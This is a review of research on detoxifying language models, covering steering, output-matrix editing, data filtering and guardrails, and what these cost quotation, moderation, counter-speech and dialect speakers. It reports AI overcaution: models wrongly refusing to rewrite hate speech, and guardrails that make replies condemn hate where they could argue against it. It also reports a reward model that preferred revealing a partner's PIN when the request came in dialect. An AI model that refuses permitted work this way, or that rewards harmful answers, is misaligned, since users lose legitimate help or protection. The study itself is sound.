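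Steering is harsher than ablation because it can push a feature's activation below zero. Suppose a feature's highest activation is 10 and a slur activates it at 4. Ablation would remove the 4, leaving 0. Steering at strength 1 subtracts 10, leaving −6, and steering at strength 2.5 subtracts 25, leaving −21. Constant steering also changes tokens where the feature was inactive, leaving −10 at strength 1.

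Goyal and colleagues did not test these rules on matched quotations and insults, so the next table is an inference. It assumes that the feature is active on a slur, whether it is used or quoted, and inactive on all other words.

| Text | Constant | Per input | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get off this bus, you [SLUR]." | changes every token | changes every token | changes the slur |
| "The driver testified that the passenger shouted '[SLUR]' twice." | changes every token | changes every token | changes the slur |
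| "He called my sister a [SLUR], and it was a vile thing to say." | changes every token | changes every token | changes the slur |
| A recipe | changes every token | changes nothing | changes nothing |

Each rule treats the insult, the testimony and the condemnation the same way. The conditional rules leave the recipe unsteered, but it had little need of that protection. The per-input rule also steers the words "a vile thing to say", because the slur earlier in the sentence has already triggered steering. The per-token rule doesn't steer those words, but their hidden states depend on the slur's altered hidden state, so the model may have less information about what was vile.

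The assumption could be wrong. If the feature were much weaker on quoted slurs, a high enough threshold would leave them unaffected. Goyal and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no significant difference in their results, but they did not look at quotations separately.

A model predicts each token from the hidden state on the token before it. If the feature is active only on the slur, the per-token rule can't stop the model from starting to write one. But many slurs are several tokens long, so steering on the first token can garble the rest.

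#### Toxicity and fluency

Goyal and colleagues used the same 1,199 prompts as Lee and colleagues, but scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Ablation reduced the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Constant steering reduced toxicity more. At the highest strength, it lowered Gemma's score to 0.11, and in layer 5 of GPT-2 it brought the score close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5.

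At steering strengths of 1.5 and above, almost all of GPT-2's output was incoherent, according to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that rated the fluency of 250 continuations. Incoherent text is rarely insulting, so the GPT-2 result is much less useful than it looks. Conditional steering kept more of GPT-2's output at least partly fluent but reduced toxicity less. Gemma stayed about as fluent as it was without steering under most settings, and per-token steering in its layer 20 worked nearly as well as constant steering.

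The judge was instructed to ignore relevance and coherence with the wider context, so a continuation that replaced a witness's quotation with a remark about the weather could get full marks for fluency and low toxicity. Goyal and colleagues also ran seven standard benchmarks, none of them about offensive language. The largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's dictionary of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average, apparently because the larger dictionary splits a broad toxic feature into narrow ones. Subtracting the narrow features together almost eliminated the increase. But narrow features might help separate use from mention. If one responded to contempt and another to the slur alone, a researcher would want to steer only the first, and combining them would lose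 the distinction.

#### A small test of mentions

*Breaking Bad Tokens* is unusual in including a test of mentions. Goyal and colleagues argue that a detoxified model should keep its knowledge of toxic language. They steered instruction-tuned Gemma with the per-token rule and asked it about the origin of a swear word, why a list of vulgar and offensive words is harmful, and why racial slurs are harmful. They read the answers themselves.

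The ordinary and steered models gave similar answers. The main difference was that the steered model censored or altered some of the offensive words, which Goyal and colleagues call "the ideal outcome". This is what one would expect from steering on the first piece of a word.

Encouragingly, the model could still explain why slurs do harm, but whether an altered mention is ideal depends on who asked for it. Asterisks take nothing away from a reader who wants to know why slurs hurt people, and as Stojnić and Lepore point out, changing a word's spelling can reduce the offence without changing the word, but a court reporter or a lexicographer would need it spelled out in full. One published answer about the swear word's history shows only the word's first letter. The model may have censored it, but Goyal and colleagues also censored the published examples for readability, so it is hard to tell.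 Three questions are also very few, and all of them are about words in general, so none required the model to quote a particular person or answer a particular insult.

Goyal and colleagues are more cautious in their ethics statement than in their reading of these answers. They warn that indiscriminate use of autoencoders could suppress legitimate discourse, and they recommend human review to avoid removing harmless profanity.

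### EigenShift and the last step before the words

A moderator has to recognise abuse without producing it. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that earlier methods confuse detecting toxicity with generating it. AURA, for example, looks for neurons that detect toxicity and weakens them to stop the model from generating it. The paper's own method, EigenShift, tries to leave detection alone by changing only the model's final step.

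In that step, the model multiplies the last hidden state h by an output matrix W to get a list of scores z, one for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it. In LLaMA-2 7B, the matrix has 32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the same calculation as a sum of 4,096 components:

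z = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + …

Each component measures how far the hidden state extends along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a fixed strength σᵢ, and adds a pattern uᵢ that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others.

To find the components that matter for toxicity, Shaik and colleagues let the model write text and used a classifier to pick out toxic tokens. They took the hidden state just before each toxic token, since that is the state from which the model chose it, and gave each component the score

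Δᵢ = (average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens) − (average of vᵢ · h in non-toxic examples)

They selected the components with the highest scores and multiplied their strengths by a number α below 1, so that σᵢ becomes ασᵢ.

The decomposition doesn't determine the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ. Reversing both leaves the matrix unchanged but turns a Δᵢ of 2 into −2. If the ranking used Δᵢ as written rather than its absolute value, the software's arbitrary choice of signs partly determined which components were damped.

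#### Results on LLaMA-2

EigenShift reduced the share of toxic continuations in LLaMA-2 from 11.13% to 4.71% and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. A few of the many settings listed in the appendix show where the effect came from.

| α | Components changed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0 | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.28% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 8.97% | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
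| 0 | 410 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

The main result, in the bottom row, comes from setting α to 0, which deletes components instead of dampening them. This deletes a quarter of the matrix's 4,096 components, so the intervention is not very selective. Shaik and colleagues recommend starting with a gentler α of 0.9, which leaves perplexity unchanged but reduces toxicity only to about 9%.

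The second row is puzzling because weakening five components by a tenth seems to remove a sixth of the toxicity without affecting perplexity. It seems more likely that the unedited model's figure comes from a somewhat different run. If the true starting point was closer to 9.3%, the headline reduction is about half instead of 58%.

Shaik and colleagues report that AURA raised LLaMA-2's perplexity to 19.30, compared with 9.84 for EigenShift. Suau and colleagues had reported only 7.96 for AURA on the same model, so the comparison may be unfair to AURA, although the two teams could have used different Wikipedia text. EigenShift did well on some larger models, reducing toxicity in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA from 11.20% to 5.50% with almost no change in perplexity, but it had little effect in GPT-2 XL.

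#### The report of an alleged rape

Shaik and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The alleged ringleader of a". The unedited model completed the phrase with a group of men who had allegedly raped a 15-year-old girl in a park. With EigenShift, the model described the men only as accused of taking part in "the assault" of the girl. The researchers say this replaced a toxic term with a neutral one while preserving the intent.

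But the original sentence isn't toxic in any sense that matters to a moderator. It reads like a news report, uses "alleged" and "allegedly" to attribute the accusation to someone else, and doesn't approve of the crime. The men are accused of rape, and "assault" is vaguer and could mean that they punched her. The model invented this case, so nobody was misinformed, but the same substitution in a summary of a real trial would leave out the charge. The researchers chose this as their best example, but it shows a kind of mistake that a method targeting words rather than attitudes will tend to make.

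The same thing should happen to a quoted slur, although this is again an inference. After "the passenger shouted", the model's hidden state has to favour the slur if the model is to finish the testimony correctly. EigenShift targets the production of toxic words, so it weakens the components that favour them even when the model is quoting someone.

#### Can the edited model still recognise abuse?

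Changing the output matrix can't affect the hidden states of a text that the model reads, because they come earlier in the calculation. If a probe on LLaMA-2 could distinguish an insult from a rebuttal before the edit, it will give exactly the same answers afterwards. This is a real advantage over AURA and over steering in a middle layer. (Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both to read words and to write them, so a researcher has to edit a separate copy.)

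However, a chatbot can only report what it has recognised by writing words, and it uses the edited matrix to choose every word. If a user asks which slur a post contains, or what crime a defendant is charged with, the hidden state could contain the right answer while the edited matrix makes a different word more likely. The edit might also make labels such as "racist" less likely if their scores depend on the deleted components.

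The appendices contain no test of detection before and after the edit. Shaik and colleagues compared edited and unedited models on questions about algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy, where accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. To compare layers with neurons, they also tested how well hidden states separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and found an AUC of about 0.63 on the Jigsaw data. Repeating that test after the edit would reveal nothing new, since the hidden states would be the same. It would be more informative to ask both versions of a model to label HateCheck's denouncements and copy out the hateful words in them.

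### What the toxicity scores reward

All these experiments depend on classifiers that react strongly to particular words. According to Detoxify's model card, *toxic bert* on Hugging Face, a comment with swearing or insults is likely to count as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, an article by Detoxify's developers in Scientific American, gives the example of "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which gets a toxicity score of 99.7%. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, also by the developers and published by Unitary, describes the same weakness in a version designed to be less biased.

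Perspective also often rates harmless profanity as toxic. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, collected real comments in which the profanity was harmless, and Perspective gave 61% of them a toxicity score above 0.9. It gave scores that high to 87% of the toxic comments containing profanity, so it distinguishes the two kinds to some extent.

Goyal and colleagues compared Detoxify with Perspective on one set of continuations and found a correlation of 0.91. They conclude that their results reflect genuine toxicity and not a quirk of one classifier. But two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suau and colleagues compared Perspective with seven public classifiers. The one they chose was trained on Jigsaw data and agreed substantially with Perspective (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Those trained on other datasets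 agreed much less, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.47. Jigsaw also develops Perspective, so much of the agreement may come from shared data and shared ideas about what to label.

The problem is worse for quotation because the classifier usually scores only the continuation. Suppose the prompt is "The driver testified that the passenger shouted" and the model correctly adds "'[SLUR]' twice". The words that show this is testimony are all in the prompt, so even a perfect judge of use and mention would struggle if given only the slur and the word "twice".

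The scores can also miss hostility. Baheti and colleagues' chatbot offended people by agreeing, in clean language, with abusive comments, and a reply such as "Finally, somebody with the guts to admit it" would probably score as harmless. An intervention that removed every slur but left the contempt would therefore score very well, and better than one that removed the contempt but let the model quote offensive language accurately.

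Combining measures doesn't solve this. Shaik and colleagues propose a single score that rises when toxicity falls and drops when perplexity changes:

score = 2TR / (T + R), with R = 1 / (1 + |P|)

T is the proportional reduction in toxicity and P is the proportional change in perplexity. For the main result on LLaMA-2, T is 0.577 and P is 0.580, which gives a score of 0.60. T goes up whether a model stops abusing people or stops quoting abuse. P would reflect the loss of quoted abuse only if the text used to measure perplexity contained a lot of it.

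Newer papers mostly use the same kind of evaluation. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) both use a toxicity classifier, perplexity and a test of general knowledge. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a measure of how varied the model's wording is, which would detect a model that gave everyone the same bland reply. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also checks whether the text stays on topic, which is useful, but testimony about an insult can stay on topic even when the insult is lost. The paper's method moves every hidden state from "toxic" towards "non-toxic" without first checking whether it is toxic, so, like constant steering, it makes no exception for testimony that quotes an insult.

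*CausalDetox* (2026) changes selected attention heads instead. It compares examples of the model's output and concludes that the method removes the toxic attribute while preserving the general context. Reading the outputs can reveal a softened report that would score well, but the EigenShift example shows that this helps only if the reader counts the softening as a fault.

### Tests that are missing

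*DExperts* (2021), which presented an earlier method that adjusts a model's word probabilities, noted the gap between toxicity and what a classifier measures. It expressed the hope that future systems would adapt to different users and treat reclaimed slurs appropriately. None of the main suppression experiments since then has tested this, and their only tests of mentions are the three questions in *Breaking Bad Tokens*.

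The tests would be simple to run. A researcher would give the same requests to the edited and unedited models, because a small model such as GPT-2 may fail at many of them even without the edit.

| What to test | A suitable request | A failure that the usual scores would reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copy a witness's statement exactly | The model replaces the slur with a milder word |
| Moderation | Say which of two posts abuses someone, and quote the abusive words | The model calls both posts "inappropriate" and quotes neither |
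| Counter-speech | Answer a post which claims that [GROUP] are born thieves | The model praises kindness and never mentions the claim |
| Reclaimed slurs | Correct the spelling of "Proud [SLUR] here" | The model deletes the name that the speaker chose for herself |

Researchers could also measure the speaker's attitude separately from the wording. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) treats detoxification and stance (whether the speaker is for or against something) as separate steering tasks, each with its own data. Measuring stance after steering a model away from toxicity could show whether its output had become less hostile or only more politely worded. It could also show whether a condemnation had weakened along with the abuse it condemned.

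## What suppression costs counter-speech, moderation and talk about discrimination

The main suppression experiments hardly tested quotation, but other studies have measured damage to related abilities, such as arguing against hate, detecting abuse and recognising that a text may be about race. Some of these studies changed hidden states, while others changed the training data, the instructions or the final output.

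Such damage can have two causes. The model may represent abuse and talk about abuse in much the same way, so that weakening one weakens the other. Or it may represent them separately but follow a cautious policy, such as refusing or changing the subject whenever hostile text appears. If a new instruction restores the ability without retraining, the cause is probably policy. If the model still does badly after researchers train it for the task, it probably lacks information it needs.

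### Counter-speech with and without guardrails

In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety guardrails weaken replies to hate speech. Their guardrail was only an instruction at the start of the prompt to be caring and respectful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. They used the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct because it seemed to have had no safety training. Without the guardrail, it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 unsafe requests, compared with 20 for the next version.

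The hate speech came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers selected 227 posts that gave at least one reason for a conclusion and asked Mistral to answer them in no more than two sentences. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. Average cogency, meaning the amount and logic of the supporting arguments, was 3.04 with the guardrail and 3.38 without it (p = 0.017). The volunteers found the two sets about equally polite and free of hatred. OpenAI's moderation service also gave them nearly equal safety scores (0.989 and 0.985 out of 1).

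One of the posts claimed that no amount of aid would civilise [GROUP]. With the guardrail, Mistral called the statement "harmful and unethical" and urged people to create a more just society. Without it, Mistral replied that scientific evidence does not support the argument that [GROUP] are uncivilised, and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. The first reply mostly condemns the post, while the second argues against it. People usually have to repeat a claim to argue against it, so an instruction to avoid prejudiced content may lead a model to condemn the claim instead.

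Both versions of Mistral had the same weights, so this is a clear case of policy. The model could write the better arguments, but the instruction made it less likely to do so. The size of the effect is less certain, since the result would not stay significant after a strict correction for testing four qualities. The loss depended on the request. When the prompt asked for a general reply, cogency was 2.78 with the guardrail and 3.53 without. Telling the guarded model to attack the stereotype behind the post raised its score to 3.27, closing about two thirds of the gap. Bonaldi and colleagues suspect that safety training could limit models more deeply than an instruction does, but this experiment did not test that.

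Newer studies of counter-speech have not repeated the comparison. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* reports that replies from three more recent models were often wordy and suited to college-educated readers. Asking the models for an emotional tone made the replies more readable and empathetic. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that replies adapted to their context can be more persuasive, and that automatic quality scores agree poorly with human judgements. This poor agreement is a good reason to trust the volunteers' ratings of Mistral more than the automatic ones.

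Researchers also keep using the same examples. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies of counter-speech. Close to half used an existing dataset, and 66% of those used some version of CONAN, a collection that dates from 2019. A recent model may have been trained on CONAN's expert replies, so a good reply may come from memory rather than an ability to argue.

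Refusals to rewrite hate speech also seem to come mostly from policy rather than an inability to rewrite the text. Im and colleagues translated English texts into Chinese, asked for a polite version in Chinese, and translated the result back, which reduced false refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that when a model wrongly refuses a request, tokens that could begin a helpful answer are still among its candidates for the next token. Their method compares the model's token probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction to find which tokens the instruction favours. It then makes those tokens more or less likely, depending on the request. Across five benchmarks, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. The method changes only the choice of output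 tokens, so at least some wrongful refusals can be avoided without changing what the model represents.

### What filtering the training data removes

A developer can withdraw an instruction in seconds, but a model that never saw certain texts in training may lack what it would have learned from them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to remove toxic pages from C4, a large collection of web text, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. The researchers measured how often each model wrote toxic text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of hate speech and measured how well it identified new ones. The last two columns show changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

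| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on a list of bad words | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Moderate filters greatly reduced toxic writing and only slightly weakened toxicity identification. The strictest filter weakened identification more, mainly on difficult examples. On the hardest test, a round of the adversarial collection DynaHate, AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly subtle statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

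The strictly filtered models probably did worse because they had learned less about hostile language. A refusal policy can't explain these losses, because the researchers fine-tuned every model to identify toxicity. The smaller amount of training text isn't enough to explain them either. When Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality pages instead, they kept only 45.6% of the text, but identification improved by 1.8%.

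The list of bad words, the crudest filter in the table, removes a page that quotes a listed word in court testimony as readily as a page of abuse. It harmed identification as much as removing pages that scored above 0.5 and reduced toxic writing less, though it also removed slightly less text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added toxic text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus between 0% and 25% of the total from 4chan, an anonymous forum. They expected this to make toxicity easier to remove later.

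Their reasoning was that a model usually has more properties to represent than its hidden states have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a property i as its largest overlap with any other property j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each direction v has length 1, so the result is between 0 and 1. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in training was highly entangled, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

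Subtracting a highly entangled toxicity direction would also weaken whatever overlaps with it, such as the anger in a condemnation of a slur.

The OLMo results are consistent with this reasoning. In the table, toxicity is a score from 0 to 100 for the model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
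|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean | strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | none | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions suffered less. Preference training also left it less toxic, with a score of 27.45 compared with 38.86 for the clean model. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

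Both studies found that exposure to toxic text helps a model identify it. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers must accept more toxic output to improve this ability, but they measured that output without steering. Li and colleagues show that steering can reduce the trade-off, at least in a small model. The benefit depends on keeping the steering in place, because without it the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained on clean data.

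It is less clear whether training on 4chan helps a model separate use from mention. The forum differs from ordinary web pages in vocabulary, attitude and style at once. Among the 50 tokens closest to a toxicity probe, Li and colleagues counted about 11 toxic tokens for the model trained on 4chan and 6 for the clean model. Part of the improvement may therefore be a cleaner direction for offensive words, and subtracting that direction would still damage quotation. However, probes also became about one percentage point more accurate on average on ToxiGen, where vocabulary is less useful. Adding testimony and counter-speech to the training text along with 4chan would be a more direct way to teach the difference.

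### Aligned models and the word "black"

Discussing discrimination requires a model to recognise when race may be at issue. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment, which trains a model to be helpful and safe, can make it less likely to recognise this. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative words.

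Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. But it raised the share of implicit pairings that linked "black" with the negative word from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

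When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's biased pairings fell to 38.5%. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as for the ambiguous words. This suggested that the aligned model treated "black" as a colour unless the prompt made race obvious.

To check this internally, Sun and colleagues used the smaller 8-billion-parameter models. They took the hidden state on "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question that asked whether a missing word referred to race or color. They repeated this for each layer and computed

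race blindness = (average rise in the probability of "color") − (average rise in the probability of "race")

A positive score means that the inserted state pushes the answer towards colour.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

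In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as colours and very differently from names. The effect of inserting them also varied across layers in nearly the same way as for colours, with a correlation of 0.944. Sun and colleagues propose that representing race activates the model's safety training, which suppresses the stereotype. On this account, representing only a colour doesn't activate that training, so the stereotype isn't suppressed.

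The researchers interpret the base model's scores near zero as awareness of both meanings. But it also scored near zero on the names, where race should have been obvious, so this test may not work well on the base model. A second method gives better support. The researchers had each model describe its own hidden states in words, and on implicit prompts the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race.

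The 91.4% is also not a pure measure of racial prejudice. If "black" means only a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may reflect the colour of guns. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. Failing to consider the racial interpretation is itself a problem for moderation. A landlord who writes "white only, please" could mean paint or tenants, and a model that considers only paint will miss the discrimination if the landlord means tenants.

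The researchers then tried to restore the missing meaning by replacing the hidden states on "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". In the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous questions received answers about race. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers reduced implicit bias to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. This effect is larger, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation because the model may have learned to criticise discrimination as well as to recognise race. One training answer, for example, attributed differences between Black and white employees' experiences to uneven enforcement and corporate bias. Some fine-tuned versions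 also failed to choose an answer more often, in 17.4% of responses when the researchers trained only late layers, compared with 3.7% for the early layers and 0.7% before fine-tuning.

The aligned model still had the concept of race, since names brought it out, but it failed to activate that concept here. It was not refusing to talk about race. Inserting the concept changed its answers, so the loss is at least partly one of representation. A similar problem could arise if researchers ablated a feature for slurs or race to prevent offensive output, because the same feature may help the model recognise that it should object. Sun and colleagues did not test slurs, so this remains a prediction.

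### Detoxification and minority speech

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, gave an early warning about these side effects. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium:

- fine-tuning the model on non-toxic text, which changes its weights
- adjusting its hidden states with a toxicity classifier while it writes
- combining its word probabilities with those of a second model
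- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

They tested the results on tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, which is more typical of white Americans. They also collected harmless tweets that named minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Adjusting the hidden states multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that named minorities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. When the researchers strengthened the method that combines two models, that ratio rose to almost 400.

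Crowd workers also compared continuations of 100 prompts. All four methods made GPT-2 more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African American English. In one example, the speaker confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman, and the model with adjusted hidden states continues with a remark about Michigan.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the toxicity data. Annotators often misjudge dialect they don't know, and comments that name minorities are often abusive because minorities receive so much abuse. Their experiments support this explanation, since the four methods intervene at different points but share the same labelled data. One method keeps the least toxic of ten continuations and leaves GPT-2 unchanged, yet it still made the continuations worse for dialect speakers. So the harm doesn't show that GPT-2 itself represents dialect and toxicity in the same way, because the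 classifier that scores the continuations could be confusing the two.

Later papers describe similar problems at other stages. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence on moderation, including a study in which a toxicity service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

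Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score answers and so help shape what a chatbot learns to say. They used rules to translate a test set into African American English. All 17 models then matched the preferred answers less often, by 4 percentage points on average. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher when the same question was in dialect. So a safeguard can also protect people less when a request is in dialect.

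The reward models also gave lower scores to the translated answers, but the evidence is mixed. On pairs that people had written or translated, 11 of the 17 models gave higher average scores to African American English. The human-written test had no prompts, which may have affected the scores. Still, awkward translations may explain some of the apparent bias against dialect.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) controlled better for unfamiliar wording by testing text filters for image generators on several dialects and on text with a matching amount of typing errors. The errors barely changed the filters' performance, while some dialects changed it substantially. Indian English had almost no effect, so the filters were not reacting to non-standard grammar in general.

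Removing safeguards doesn't necessarily help dialect speakers. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared a normal and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions in African American English. The uncensored version was about as accurate but simplified its explanations even more, raising their readability score by 11%.

### The case for blunt suppression

A rule against every slur is easy to apply and does not require anyone to judge intent. It may also spare readers some pain. In Italian experiments, Cepollaro and colleagues found that people still take some offence when a speaker is only reporting someone else's slur. Dinkar and colleagues cite evidence that misogynistic abuse affects around half of women and often makes them uncomfortable online, and note that bystanders can suffer too.

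This is a good argument for hiding slurs from readers who did not ask to see them, but a platform can mask the slurs with asterisks and keep the rest of the sentence. It is a weaker argument for vague counter-speech. In the Mistral experiment, removing the guardrail improved the arguments without making the replies noticeably less safe. However, the replies rarely contained toxic content with or without the guardrail, so the experiment provides little evidence about replies that quote slurs.

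Pretexts are a more difficult problem. Someone who wants to abuse [GROUP] can put the abuse in quotation marks or pretend to be asking for a translation. If quotation always excused a slur, people would exploit the exception. In Maskey and colleagues' experiment, the steering that eliminated over-refusals also cut proper refusals by more than half. Qi and colleagues avoided such a loss with their output method, so loosening a safeguard doesn't have to cause one. But neither study tested false claims of quotation. Gligorić and colleagues' counter-speech doesn't test them either, because experts wrote it in good faith.

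Missed abuse does more harm where abuse is more common. With Gligorić and colleagues' detailed instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer rebuttals but missed slightly more hateful statements. At the measured rates, using the instructions on a forum that receives 100 attacks and 100 rebuttals would save about seven rebuttals from removal and let about two more attacks through. That is worthwhile unless missing an attack does more than three times as much harm as removing a rebuttal.

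On a forum with 1,000 attacks and 100 rebuttals, the instructions would still save about seven rebuttals from removal but let about 24 more attacks through. The blunter prompt would then be better unless removing a rebuttal did more than three times as much harm as missing an attack. The figures come from an old model and a small set of texts, but they show that a blunt rule can be reasonable on a forum full of abuse.

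Blunt refusals may also protect the groups that most need protection from generated abuse, but they give some of those groups less help in dealing with abuse that already exists. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were especially likely to refuse harmful requests about transgender people, Jews, Muslims and Mexicans. Im and colleagues found that texts about nationality and religion were also overrepresented among wrongly refused requests to detoxify hate speech.

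The strictest training-data filter that Longpre and colleagues tried halved the model's toxic writing but made the model worse at detecting abuse. Since moderation mainly requires detecting abuse, this is a reason against strict filtering, at least for moderation models. A developer could train such a model on unfiltered text and mask slurs in what it shows to the public, while still letting moderators see the original words.
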